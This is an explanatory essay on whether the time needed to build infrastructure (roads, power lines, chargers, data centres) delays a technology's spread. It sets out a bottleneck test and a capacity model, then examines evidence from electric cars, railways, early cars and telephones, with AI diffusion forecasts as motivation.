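# Does the time needed to build infrastructure delay a technology after it has been invented?

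## What does it mean to say that infrastructure is a bottleneck?

New technologies usually take years or decades to go from a first working version to everyday use. Some of that time is spent building infrastructure. Motorists need roads, factories with electric motors need power lines, and companies that offer AI models need data centres, which are buildings full of computers that run the models. In most of these cases, most of the construction came after the technology worked. Whether the construction also delayed the technology is a separate question, and the answer helps predict how soon a new technology, including AI, is likely to change an economy.

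### Invention, adoption and diffusion

Invention is the point at which someone first shows that a technology works. In an example from the technology historian Arnulf Grübler, the invention of nuclear power came in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago showed that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible. Sixteen years later the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to generate commercial electricity, a step that Grübler, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, calls innovation. Some forty years after that, more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20 per cent of American electricity. Counting from Fermi's reactor rather than from Shippingport makes the delay sixteen years longer, so a claim that a technology spread slowly means little without a stated starting point.

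Adoption is the decision of one person or organisation to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of its use through an economy as those decisions add up. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004), points out that a potential adopter is usually choosing between adopting now and waiting. Most of the costs come at the start and the buyer cannot recover them, while the benefits arrive gradually over years, so a buyer who is unsure of the benefits has a sound reason to wait. This waiting slows diffusion even where everything physical that the technology needs is in place.

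A graph of the share of users against time usually looks like a stretched S. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens once most of the likely users have joined. The economist Zvi Griliches found this pattern in 1957, when he traced the spread of hybrid corn across American states. Later researchers found it for a wide range of technologies, according to *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a 2026 chapter from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Hall plots such a curve for electric motors in American factories. Motors supplied about 4 per cent of manufacturing horsepower in 1898. Their share began to rise quickly in about 1910 and levelled off at around 90 per cent by about 1940, presumably because other engines suited a few specialised jobs better.

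Hall describes two standard explanations for the curve's shape. In the first, a few buyers gain a great deal from the technology, most gain a moderate amount and some gain little. As the price falls, each buyer adopts the technology once the gain exceeds the cost, and the curve is steepest when the large middle group adopts. In the second, everyone may gain equally, but people hear about the technology from neighbours who already have it, so adoption speeds up until few non-users remain.

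Under both explanations, adoption follows an S-curve even when no infrastructure is missing, so a slow start alone is poor evidence that infrastructure held a technology back. WIPO cautions that the S-curve fits the data after the fact and does not explain why adoption begins slowly or what triggers the acceleration. It also notes that many technologies spread less smoothly, with sudden jumps, slowdowns or successive waves as improved versions replace earlier ones.

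### Three kinds of buildup

Infrastructure is long-lived physical capacity that people need before they can use a technology at scale. It comes in two forms, both distinct from the changes that users have to make in their own affairs. Writers on technology often call all three "buildup". The car is a convenient example because it needed all three at once.

Roads, power lines and telephone lines are shared networks, meaning infrastructure that many users depend on at the same time. A single motorist cannot sensibly build a road, and a short stretch is of little use to anyone, so somebody has to pay for a large part of the network before most of its users arrive.

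Production capacity consists of the factories, equipment and supply chains that make a technology or run it for its users. It includes car factories, and also data centres, since they run AI models for customers. Data centres also rely on a shared network, the electricity grid, and a shortage of either data centres or grid capacity can limit how many customers a model's owner can serve.

Organisational change consists of the new layouts, skills, procedures and rules that users need in order to benefit from a technology. A bakery that replaces its horse and cart with a van has to find someone who can drive, plan longer delivery rounds and perhaps bake earlier to supply more distant customers. These changes take time and money, and the bakery gains little from the van without them, but they are not infrastructure.

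Coyle (2025), in *Time to expand definition of infrastructure in AI age*, argues that a serious definition of infrastructure should include intangible assets as well as physical ones. That may be sensible for a government deciding what to invest in, but it is better to separate physical and organisational constraints when studying delay, because their remedies differ. For example, another power line does not help a factory whose managers have not worked out how to use the electricity they already have.

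### The two positions

One position, the built-afterwards view, is that infrastructure is a consequence of a useful technology, because investors and governments build it when there is money to be made or public demand to satisfy. Carmakers sold cars before there was a network of roads fit for them. Electricity companies strung most of their lines once there were lamps and motors to supply, and technology companies built many of today's AI data centres after language models had proved popular. On this view, forecasters should not add years to a forecast just because a new technology lacks its infrastructure. The view claims both that infrastructure comes later and that its absence causes no delay, but the second claim does not follow from the first and needs its own argument.

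On the long-buildup view, a new technology changes little until there are enough working machines, networks to connect them, and people who have rearranged their work around them. The economist Michael Spence, in an essay on interest.co.nz, expects AI to follow a J-curve, in which heavy early spending on physical infrastructure, software, business models, data and skills lowers productivity before the benefits appear. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes a similar delay with steam power, citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, decades into the Industrial Revolution. Steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, and the full benefit required moving workers into factories. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also arrive at a timescale of decades for AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's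 *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

People who hold the long-buildup view tend to count physical and organisational work together, which makes the view easier to defend than a narrower claim about infrastructure. If firms took forty years to reorganise around a machine, the buildup was long, but they were not necessarily waiting for roads, power lines or factories.

### Why forecasters of AI care

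AI is a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The economic effect of such a technology depends on how widely people use it, and forecasts of how quickly AI will transform the economy differ greatly. In Cotra and Narayanan's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan expected economically transformative effects to unfold "gradually over decades". Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, saw a good chance that the transition would take "a short few years".

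Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also expects a delay of years. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he supposed that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses" might exist within one to two years. He estimated that the industry's revenue would reach trillions of dollars one or two years after that, possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. He described diffusion as fast, "but not infinitely fast". The obstacles he listed inside large companies were mostly organisational: legal review, security permissions, compliance, and managers who must explain the purchase to the people below them. He said data centres take a year or two to build.

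Patel suspected that if companies are not adopting AI systems, the systems may not yet be good enough, and "diffusion" may be an excuse. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, even though hiring is slow and risky, and an AI system that could really do the job ought to be easier to bring in than a new employee. Amodei disagreed, pointing out that large enterprises adopt even an easily installed coding tool many months later than individual developers and start-ups do. Still, Patel's objection raises a possible cause of delay that both positions on infrastructure can overlook, which is the limits of the technology itself.

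If computing capacity (the chips, data centres and electricity available to train and run AI models) limits the use of AI, the pace of construction sets the pace of the economic effect, and a forecaster should study building times. If firms' habits are the limit, doubling the number of data centres would leave much of the new capacity idle. Misjudging the limit can also be expensive for the builders. Amodei said a company that orders data centres for demand that arrives a couple of years late could be ruined.

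Software and physical work may also need separate forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. But it accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where people must build robots and refit factories, though it does not describe these barriers as insurmountable.

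### A test for bottlenecks

Infrastructure is a bottleneck at a given date if the technology would have been used more at that date had the infrastructure been free and instantly available, with everything else unchanged. If use would not have been higher, infrastructure was not a bottleneck at that date, even if the technology needed a lot of it.

Let U(t) be actual use at date t, and let U\*(t) be what use would be at that date if the infrastructure were free and available immediately. Infrastructure is a bottleneck at date t when U\*(t) is greater than U(t). We can measure the gap as the amount of use missing at a given date or as the number of years by which a given level of use is delayed. For example, if half of all workshops had electric motors in 1925, but would have had them in 1920 with free and instant power lines, then the need for power lines delayed that level of use by five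 years.

Suppose a town has 200 workshops, all on streets where the power lines have spare capacity. An electric motor costs more than most of the owners earn in a year, and only ten have bought one. Those ten motors could not run without the lines. But if the electricity company doubled the lines' capacity and made them free to use, the number of motors would stay at ten, because the other owners still could not afford one. If motors cost half as much, the number might rise to sixty. The lines are therefore necessary, but the bottleneck is the price of motors.

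The motors in the example may be expensive because few factories make them. In that case the town does have a shortage of infrastructure, but in production capacity rather than in its shared network. Saying that "infrastructure" is or is not the bottleneck is therefore too vague without specifying which piece.

Whether infrastructure is the bottleneck can also change over time. Suppose ten years later motors are cheap and 150 owners want one, but the lines can supply only 100 of them. Free and instant lines would now add 50 users, so the network has become the bottleneck. If a new line takes two years to build, those 50 owners may wait two years, even though the town had more power than it could use a decade earlier.

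Testing one constraint at a time, with everything else unchanged, can miss a bottleneck when two constraints bind at the same level. If the lines can supply exactly 100 motors and exactly 100 owners can afford them, extra lines alone would add no users, and neither would cheaper motors alone, but both together would. The test therefore has to be applied to the pair as well as to each constraint.

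Researchers can't observe how quickly a technology would have spread if its infrastructure had already existed, but they can compare places that received a network early with similar places that received it late. They can also look at people who had access to the network and still didn't adopt the technology. If many workshops on a street had electricity but no electric motors, that is good evidence that something other than the power lines was the obstacle.

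The effect of infrastructure can be hard to separate from other causes of delay, as with electric cars. They have taken longer to reach new countries than other recent technologies. WIPO attributes this to charging networks and grid capacity, which take time and investment to build, but adds that government incentives for buyers came late. Free chargers on every street would probably have put more electric cars on the road, but we can't work out how many more from WIPO's account, because it doesn't separate the delay due to infrastructure from the delay due to late incentives.

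Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people in virtually every country had tried it, which WIPO credits to the existing internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that instant availability removed one bottleneck but probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to learn what the tools are good for and organisations change more slowly still. They differ from WIPO partly because WIPO was describing how soon people first tried the technology, whereas they care about how much people use it and for what. Without the internet, the early worldwide trial of ChatGPT would have been impossible, but a lack of infrastructure does not explain why an office worker who tried it once in 2022 never used it again.

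## If infrastructure is built after the invention, does it follow that it causes no delay?

People who argue that infrastructure is built after the invention cite the order of events, builders' incentives, or the reuse of existing infrastructure. Each argument needs a further premise to show that infrastructure causes no delay.

### Chronology

The argument from chronology is that missing infrastructure cannot be much of an obstacle, because many technologies have spread even though no major technology had its infrastructure in place when it was invented.

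It is roughly right that most of the infrastructure was built after the invention, but it does not follow that building it caused no delay. Only work that remains to be done after an invention can delay it, so the fact that most of the work came afterwards leaves the question open. For example, a café that orders its coffee machine on opening day cannot sell coffee until the machine arrives.

The list of successes is also a biased sample, because it omits any invention that failed for lack of infrastructure. Even for the successes, we cannot tell from a technology's spread how much sooner it could have spread. The argument therefore has to assume that builders finished the infrastructure before most people would otherwise have wanted the technology. That may be true in some cases, but we would need dates to show it.

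### Incentives

According to the argument from incentives, builders add capacity as fast as is profitable. If they build slowly, either few people want the technology yet or it does not work well enough.

Electric cars in Norway fit this account. Norway exempted them from its registration fee in 1996 and from its 25 per cent value-added tax in 2001, as Springel (2020) describes in *Network Externality and Subsidy Structure in Two-Sided Markets*. This was a large advantage, because the registration fee on cars with combustion engines averages about half of the manufacturer's suggested price. But carmakers did not market electric models commercially until years later, and the electric share of new car sales was still close to zero in 2010, so a network of charging stations in 2005 would have had hardly any cars to serve. By 2015 the electric share was above 20 per cent.

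An engineer's essay, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, extends the argument to physical capital in general. It accepts that nobody could build ten times today's stock of capital in ten years with today's technology, but attributes this to expense rather than a fixed limit on speed. For example, much of the price of an MRI scanner covers skilled labour spread over few machines, so cheaper skilled labour would allow faster building. A commenter replied that people would still need time to decide what was worth making and to check the results.

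Even if infrastructure is built slowly only because it is expensive, the wait for it may still delay a technology, because some people who would use free infrastructure will not pay what it costs to build. Suppose one farmer owns no electric machines and would ignore a power line even if it were free. Her neighbour would use a line but would not pay enough to cover the cost of building it. An electricity company would be right to build neither line and would describe demand as weak in both cases, but the lack of a line delays only the neighbour.

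The argument from incentives therefore works only if either demand would be weak even if infrastructure were free, or builders can respond quickly and their profits reflect what the infrastructure is worth to its users.

### Reuse

Many new technologies run at first on infrastructure built for something else, as early cars did on roads made for carts. In the early years of electric cars, most American owners charged them overnight from an ordinary 120-volt outlet at home, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Improving electric vehicle sales may require solving unique chicken and egg problem*. People who can charge at home still usually do. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that the world had more than 43 million private charging points in 2025, for about 76 million electric cars and other light vehicles.

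A technology can start quickly by reusing existing infrastructure. It avoids delay altogether only if that infrastructure also suits later users, or if builders expand it before it fills up. A household with a driveway can charge an electric car from the house, but a family in a flat who park on the street usually cannot. If the first million buyers have driveways and the next million do not, reuse only postpones the shortage of places to charge.

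### A model of capacity and demand

These premises are mostly about whether capacity is ready before or after people want to use it. A simple model makes the comparison explicit.

Suppose a technology needs N times the initial amount of capacity to serve everyone who will eventually want it. The lead time, L, is the wait between the decision to build and the first usable capacity. After that, capacity doubles every d years. Growing N-fold takes log2(N) doublings, so full capacity is ready after

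L + d × log2(N) years.

With N = 64, L = 2 and d = 1, capacity has to double six times, which takes six years on top of the two-year lead time, so the infrastructure is ready after eight years.

Suppose all the infrastructure is built after the invention and its capacity is ready in year 8. Demand matures in the year when users would fill all of that capacity if it were free and instantly available. If demand takes 10 years to mature, because the product is still expensive or unreliable, the capacity is ready two years early and infrastructure causes no delay. If demand takes only 3 years, users wait until year 8, a delay of 5 years.

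The shortage eases over those five years. In year 3 there is capacity for only 2 of the 64 units that people want, or about 3 per cent. By year 7 there is capacity for half, and the last doubling provides the rest.

The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years until capacity is ready | Delay if demand matures in year 3 | Delay if demand matures in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
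| N = 64, L = 2, d = 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Lead time is 4 years | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Doubling time is 2 years | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| Building starts 3 years before the invention | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Building starts 3 years after the invention | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Efficiency gains cut N to 16 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Making the doubling time twice as long adds six years, while making the lead time twice as long adds two. The pace of expansion matters more than the wait for the first power line or factory if a technology has to grow a great deal, but the wait matters more if it only has to double.

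Building can start before the invention is finished if somebody wants the capacity for another purpose or is willing to gamble on the invention. Builders may instead order nothing until they see customers. If building takes 8 years and begins only when demand matures in year 3, the delay is the full 8 years.

Efficiency gains, which are important for AI, reduce the capacity needed for each use. Each time that requirement halves, the buildout needs one fewer doubling. If efficiency doubles every year from the date of the invention, then by year 4 each unit of capacity does the work of 16 original units. The 4 units that exist by then are enough, and the delay falls from 5 years to 1. But a more efficient technology is usually cheaper to use, so people may want more of it. If the number of tasks people want done doubles each time the capacity needed per task halves, N stays at 64. Lower prices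 can also make demand mature sooner, which lengthens the delay.

Public charging for electric cars gives an idea of how much a network may need to grow and how fast it does. Atlas Public Policy's *Investment in Public EV Charging in the United States* (2020) reported that the American network had to grow to between 4 and 16 times its 2017 size by 2025 to serve the expected number of cars. That is two to four doublings in eight years, or one every two to four years. Figures from ICCT's *Global Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Market Monitor (2024)* (2025) show that the number of public chargers grew by 21 per cent a year in the United States, 35 per cent in Europe and 52 per cent in China between 2022 and 2024. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 3.6, 2.3 and 1.7 years. Sixteenfold growth would take more than 14 years at the American rate and less than 7 at the Chinese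 rate.

Companies build less where they expect fewer customers, so these rates do not measure how fast companies are able to build. Atlas Public Policy described the business case for public charging stations as "challenging". Slow growth in chargers may therefore result from weak demand, as the argument from incentives predicts. We cannot use the model to settle this, because it assumes that demand matures and capacity grows independently, and for electric cars each affects the other.

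### Time to build

The argument from incentives assumes that builders respond promptly to profit. One obstacle is that construction takes time, so capacity that would be profitable today exists only if somebody decided to build it years ago.

Economists call this time to build, a term from Kydland and Prescott's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982). They modified a standard model of economic growth so that new productive capital takes more than one period to construct, and fitted it to quarterly data for the post-war American economy. They wanted to explain booms and recessions, not the spread of technologies, but the assumption matters for both. When demand rises unexpectedly, companies can only use their existing factories until the new ones are finished.

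Economists disagree about how well the model explains investment. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) later tested a very similar model. Its results conflicted with the original ones, and the model left much of the variation in spending on buildings and equipment unexplained. This weakens the model as an account of business cycles, but it does not change the fact that large projects take years. Construction is also only part of the wait, because a company must first design the project, raise money and obtain permits. Christiano and Todd emphasize this planning stage in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1996).

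Construction time would cause no delay if builders could foresee demand. A company that knew customers would arrive in year 3, and that construction took two years, would start in year 1. The difficulty arises when the company has to commit its money before it knows when customers will arrive.

Suppose a plant costs £100 million and takes two years to build. There is an even chance that it will earn £150 million, if customers want its output, or nothing, if they don't. Expected earnings are £75 million, less than the cost, so the company waits to see whether customers appear. If they do, the plant is worth building, but they have to wait two years for it. This delay happens even though the company responded correctly to its incentives. Amodei's fear of ordering data centres for demand that arrives too late comes from the same calculation.

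Builders may also be unable to collect the full value of what they build. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, owners in past infrastructure booms could not capture all the productivity gains that their infrastructure made possible, so investors lost money while society benefited. Investors who expect this will build less than users need. But the investors in those booms evidently did not expect it and built more than their eventual profits justified, so profit does not reliably predict the pace of building.

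### Mutual waiting

Infrastructure that would be profitable can also be delayed because users and builders wait for each other. Suppose a charging station in a town needs 20 electric cars nearby to cover its costs, and 100 residents would buy an electric car if the town had at least five stations. Residents won't buy cars until there are stations, and no company wants to build the first station while there are no cars. If somebody paid for five stations, the 100 residents would buy cars and all five stations would cover their costs. The stations are therefore a bottleneck, even though no company can make money by building a single station.

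Yu, Li and Tong (2015), in *Market Dynamics and Indirect Network Effects in Electric Vehicle Diffusion*, analysed this problem as a game. A single investor moves first and either builds stations at some of the available sites or keeps the money and earns interest. Consumers see the result and choose between an electric car and a petrol car. In one version of the model, the electric share of the market is

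q^b / (q^b + C).

Here q measures how attractive all the charging options are together, including charging at home, and b measures how much buyers care about charging. C is larger when electric cars are more expensive or petrol cars more appealing. If b = 1 and C = 9, raising q from 1 to 3 lifts the electric share from 10 to 25 per cent. Raising q by another 2, to 5, lifts it only to about 36 per cent. Each additional station therefore increases the electric share by less than the one before.

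The profit-seeking investor in the model builds fewer charging stations than a planner who also counted the benefits to drivers, so electric cars spread more slowly. This happens even though a single investor can build many stations at once and does not have to wait for other builders.

Another version of the model, with a different assumption about how buyers' tastes vary, has a "dead zone" where nobody buys an electric car because the density of stations is below a threshold. This threshold falls as the cars get cheaper. The dead zone disappears under the first assumption about tastes, so we cannot conclude from the theory alone that real markets have one.

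### What the studies of electric cars found

These effects are hard to estimate because cities with many electric cars also tend to have many chargers. Chargers may encourage people to buy electric cars, demand from drivers may lead to more chargers, or rich and environmentally minded residents may account for both.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2017), in *The market for electric vehicles*, studied quarterly electric car sales and charging station openings in 353 American metropolitan areas from 2011 to 2013. They found that stations increased car sales and that cars encouraged the building of stations, but the first effect was stronger. A federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers accounted for about 40 of every 100 electric cars sold. About 24 of these were due to the credit directly and 16 to feedback, as extra cars led to extra stations, which led to more cars. Spending the same money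 on stations could have been more than twice as effective at increasing sales.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The National Science Foundation described preliminary results from the same project, in which 10 per cent more stations per resident raised the electric share of a city's car market by 10.8 per cent. The researchers thought at the time that spending the money on stations could have led to five times more sales. Li warned that the numbers might change, and the published results still favoured stations, but by much less.

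Some places may have been stuck. *Technology Adoption and Critical Mass*, which also used data from American metropolitan areas, found that more than half of them faced a critical-mass constraint. A market that failed to overcome it would return to having no electric cars.

In Norway, Springel used registration records for the whole country from 2010 to 2015 and a model in which car buyers and charging station owners respond to each other. To separate cause from effect, she used instrumental variables, factors that shift one side of the market without directly affecting the other. Every 100 million kroner spent on station subsidies led to 1,423 additional electric cars, compared with 502 for the same amount spent on lowering car prices. But the benefit of station subsidies declined faster as spending rose, and at high enough spending, price subsidies became more effective. MIT CEEPR's *Technology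 Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* likewise reports that the first chargers had a lasting effect on adoption and that the effect of new ones declined as the network grew.

This pattern suggests that charging was a bottleneck mainly at the start. However, the ranking of subsidies is not the same everywhere. For Germany, Remmy (2022) found that purchase subsidies raised sales the most, while station subsidies raised overall welfare more.

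Evidence on timing is weaker. *A Graph Theoretic Approach for Exploring the Relationship between EV Adoption and Charging Infrastructure Growth* (2025) covered 137 counties in six American states and found that new chargers led to electric car purchases more quickly than purchases led to new chargers. More than 80 per cent of the counties showed a significant relationship under at least one combination of time lag and other settings. However, trying many combinations makes a chance result more likely, and the correlations between car growth and charger growth were generally weak.

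Luo (2022) compared 57 Californian counties that introduced station subsidies at different times or not at all, and found that the subsidies raised the supply of stations by 36 per cent. This supports part of the argument from incentives, because better returns led to more building. It also suggests that a lack of expected profit, rather than physical difficulty, had kept some stations from being built.

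Charging was never the only obstacle to electric cars. Battery costs fell by more than 90 per cent in about a decade, according to Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) in *Drive Down the Cost*, so the cars were still maturing while companies built the charging network. In the United States, the number of public fast chargers grew by nearly a third in 2025 while the market for electric cars weakened, as Ferris (2026) reported in *The American EV charging network is booming, report finds*. A shortage of chargers is therefore unlikely to explain the slump, though sales might have been even lower without the new ones.

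There can also be too few working chargers even where many have been built. *Charging Uncertainty* (Asensio, Buckberg and colleagues, 2025) predicted that making American chargers more reliable and giving drivers real-time information they trusted would raise the electric share of new car sales in 2030 by 8 percentage points.

These studies measure lost sales, which can be roughly converted into years of delay. Yu and colleagues report that American sales of electric cars rose from about 18,000 in 2011 to 119,000 in 2014, doubling about every 1.1 years. Li and colleagues' estimates imply that for every 100 cars sold with the tax credit, 60 would have been sold without it. Spending the same money on stations would have had twice the effect, raising sales from 60 to 140. Going from 100 to 140 is about half a doubling, so funding stations instead would have brought a given level of sales forward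 by roughly half a year. In a market growing by only 21 per cent a year, the same improvement would be worth nearly two years. The conversion does not work in places below critical mass, where sales do not grow on their own. There the delay lasts until somebody pays for the first stations or cars become cheap enough to sell without them.

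## Did railways, cars, telephones and the internet have to wait for their networks?

Electric cars and their chargers are still spreading, so it is too early to say how long the need for chargers will have delayed the cars. The longer histories of railways, cars, telephones and the internet suggest that people first use a technology on a network built for something else, and that its most valuable uses come later, once a new network is built. Dial-up internet ran on telephone lines, for example, but online video needed broadband. This pattern fits some of the four technologies better than others.

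### Railways

Coal mines in north-east England used wagonways, crude and mostly wooden rails on which men or horses pulled wagons of coal, according to Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*. Richard Trevithick put a steam engine on rails at the start of the nineteenth century, and George Stephenson designed an improved colliery locomotive in 1814. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 with wrought-iron rails, which were much less brittle than cast iron, but horses still pulled many of its trains. The Liverpool and Manchester line followed in 1830 and soon drew passengers away from stagecoaches. By 1920 people in Britain were making 1.5 billion railway journeys a year.

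Free track would have done little for steam travel in 1810, when locomotives were still weak and unreliable. By the 1830s it would have helped a great deal, because many people wanted to travel faster than by stagecoach but had to wait for a line to reach their town. Part of that wait was legal, since a railway company needed an act of Parliament to buy land compulsorily. The Stockton and Darlington obtained its act four years before it opened.

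Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1939 that promoters in the United States had built many western railways "ahead of demand", before there were enough customers to support them. In 1965 the economic historian Albert Fishlow tested this claim against Midwestern railways of the 1850s. Duran (2010), in *Was the first transcontinental railroad expected to be profitable?*, describes three signs that Fishlow looked for. If the railways had been built ahead of demand, investors would have expected losses and so required subsidies or high interest rates. The railways would also have lost money at first and become profitable as settlers arrived, and few people would have lived along the routes when the lines opened.

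Fishlow found little evidence of any of these. Subsidies were small compared with total investment. Western railways' net earnings were between 5.6 and 7.2 per cent of their construction costs, close to what investors considered reasonable, and several earned more in their early years than later. Construction also followed settlement, reaching Ohio in the early 1850s, Indiana about two years later, Illinois in the middle of the decade, and Wisconsin and Iowa at its end. In Wisconsin, Milwaukee and the seven counties that grew the most wheat covered a tenth of the state but had half of its track in 1860.

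These findings support the built-afterwards view on the order of events but count against its claim that there was no delay. A line that made money as soon as it opened probably had many customers who would have used it a year or two earlier.

Some of the customers came before the railway because they expected one, which Fishlow called anticipatory settlement. Farmers moved to land that they thought the network would soon reach, and when the railway came, some sold the land at a profit and moved further west. They might not have come without the prospect of a railway.

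Atack, Bateman and colleagues, in *Did Railroads Induce or Follow Economic Growth?*, later studied 278 Midwestern counties that had no railway in 1850, of which 195 had one by 1860. Population density grew only about 3 per cent more in those 195 counties than in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of people living in towns rose by 3.7 percentage points more, which is a lot given that the average share in 1850 was 6.7 per cent. They attribute somewhat more than half of the urbanisation in these counties during the 1850s to railways.

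The counties that later gained a railway were already growing faster in the 1840s. Their population density more than doubled in that decade, while it grew by 75 per cent in the others. Adjusting for such differences hardly changed the estimate for towns. The researchers also used government railway surveys from the 1820s and 1830s. Counties on a straight line between the endpoints of a survey were more likely to get a railway later, for reasons that presumably had little to do with their growth in the 1850s. This method gave larger but less precise estimates. However, some towns may have grown by attracting people and trade from counties without a railway, in which case the effect on the whole region was smaller.

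The Midwest's wait is harder to measure. Its first steam service began in 1837, but construction did not start in earnest until the late 1840s. Ohio had invested heavily in canals and at first tried to discourage railways. Once serious construction began, most of the counties in the study had a line within ten years, so much of the earlier wait was probably for money and political support.

Railway companies sometimes had reason to wait too. The economic historian Knick Harley, whose work Duran summarises, showed that a company makes the most money by building a line when traffic is just enough to cover the line's costs from the first day. A few companies could agree to hold off until then, but as the date approached, each was tempted to build first and capture the territory. In Kansas, construction was slow for years, then boomed even earlier than Harley's simulation implied.

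The first transcontinental railway is the best-known example of a line that may have been built ahead of demand. Asa Whitney, a merchant, proposed to Congress in 1845 that a railway be built to the Pacific, and two companies built one between 1863 and 1869 with large federal subsidies. Construction took about six of the 24 years between the proposal and the finished line. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that the Union Pacific, which built the eastern part, earned a return of 4.2 per cent in 1870 and 17.5 per cent in 1879. He called it "premature by mistake", because private investors had wrongly expected it to be unprofitable. Duran, however, compared the promoters' reports with a simulation of the decision to build, and concluded that investors had expected a profit and that this expectation was plausible.

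The historian Richard White is more critical of the project, and says in *Railroad hyperbole echoes all the way down to the dot-com frenzy* (2012) that it would have been much better to wait 30 or 40 years. On the Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* website, he argues that the two companies could make money as regional railways but not as a transcontinental one, and that their accounts were too corrupt to support a firm conclusion. Bogart (2013), reviewing White's book, describes parallel lines and dense networks in thinly populated states such as Kansas and North Dakota. By the 1890s, many of the transcontinental companies could not pay their debts. But White accepts that the West would have developed later without these railways, so early construction can prevent a delay even when it is a bad investment.

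Economists also disagree about how much railways were worth. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates much larger gains than earlier research did, because it includes the benefits of moving labour and capital to places where they were more productive. Without railways, American productivity in 1880 would have been 25 per cent lower by its estimate and about 3 per cent lower by Fogel's method, according to Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?*. Both figures compare the actual network with no railways, so neither measures the loss from a one-year delay.

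### Cars

Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, and early motorists drove on city streets and wagon roads. In 1904, only about 7 per cent of rural roads in the United States were surfaced, even counting gravel and stone. The table compares approximate mileages of surfaced road with vehicle numbers from two FRED series, *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States* and *Automobile Registrations, Total, Truck for United States*.

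| Year | Cars | Trucks | Miles of surfaced rural road | Cars per surfaced mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 55,000 | 700 | 154,000 | 0.4 |
| 1910 | 459,000 | 10,000 | 204,000 | 2 |
| 1920 | 8.2 million | 1.0 million | 369,000 | 22 |
| 1930 | 23.1 million | 3.5 million | 694,000 | 33 |

The number of cars grew more than 400-fold between 1904 and 1930, while the length of surfaced road grew about 4.5-fold. Better roads might have increased sales further, but the price of cars was probably a greater obstacle. Ford's Model T cost $850 when it went on sale in 1908 and less than $300 by the mid-1920s. Ford also built it high off the ground so that it could drive on rutted, muddy roads.

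Bad roads probably limited how far people drove more than they limited how many people bought cars. A farmer who could not drive to town in wet weather still counted as a car owner, so registration figures don't show this lost use.

Federal funding for roads followed the spread of cars. In 1916, when Americans had 3.3 million cars, Congress began to share the cost of road building with the states. In 1921, when there were 9.3 million, it concentrated the money on connected main routes. By 1956, when it funded the 41,000-mile Interstate motorway network, there were 54.2 million cars, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003). Motorists also paid for many of the roads through petrol taxes, which Oregon introduced in 1919 and every state had within about ten years. In 1900, states could not have funded the roads this way because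 they had almost no drivers to tax.

Long-distance trucking depended more on new roads. In 1919 an army convoy took 62 days to drive from Washington to San Francisco, averaging about 50 miles a day. Americans already had nearly 800,000 trucks that year, but most worked in and around towns, while railways carried goods over long distances. The number of trucks had grown about a hundredfold in ten years, so it is not evidence that a lack of highways delayed trucking in general.

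Trucks' share of intercity freight is a better guide. It rose from roughly a tenth in 1940 to a sixth in 1950 and just over a fifth in 1960. It was no higher in 1970, although much of the Interstate network opened in the 1960s. This suggests that connected, paved main roads mattered more for trucking than motorways did. The evidence is not conclusive, because total freight was growing and federal rules limited which routes trucking companies could serve. Trucks also had to improve. Early ones were slow and had solid tyres, so highways alone would not have produced a long-distance trucking industry in 1905.

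### Telephones

Every fixed-line telephone customer needs a wire to an exchange. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, the first commercial exchange opened in Connecticut in 1878, and about 35 per cent of American households had a telephone by 1920. Telegraph wires were little help because they ran between offices and stations, not into homes. Some farmers, however, used an existing network, connecting their telephones through the barbed wire on their fences.

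A fixed telephone line and its user are added at the same time, so their dates cannot show whether a lack of lines or a lack of customers slowed adoption. Waiting lists are better evidence. In 1994 India had about 8 million telephone lines and about 2.5 million people waiting for one. These people were willing to pay the going price, so a shortage of lines was clearly holding back adoption. If the network grew by 15 per cent a year, adding 2.5 million lines would take about two years, and more people would have joined the list by then.

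In the United States, the share of households with a telephone fell from about 42 per cent in 1929 to 31 per cent in 1933. The wires were still there, but many families could no longer afford the service.

High prices had also restricted the use of an older network, the British post. In 1840 the government introduced a cheap, uniform rate for letters, paid in advance. Cave and colleagues report that the number of letters more than doubled that year and by 1850 was 4.6 times its 1839 level, while the cost of managing the service less than doubled. Railways helped carry the extra letters, but the sudden increase in 1840 came from the change in prices and procedures.

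Long-distance calls needed another invention as well as wires. People could not call San Francisco from New York until 1915, 39 years after Bell's patent, because the signal faded over long distances and engineers had not yet developed a good enough amplifier.

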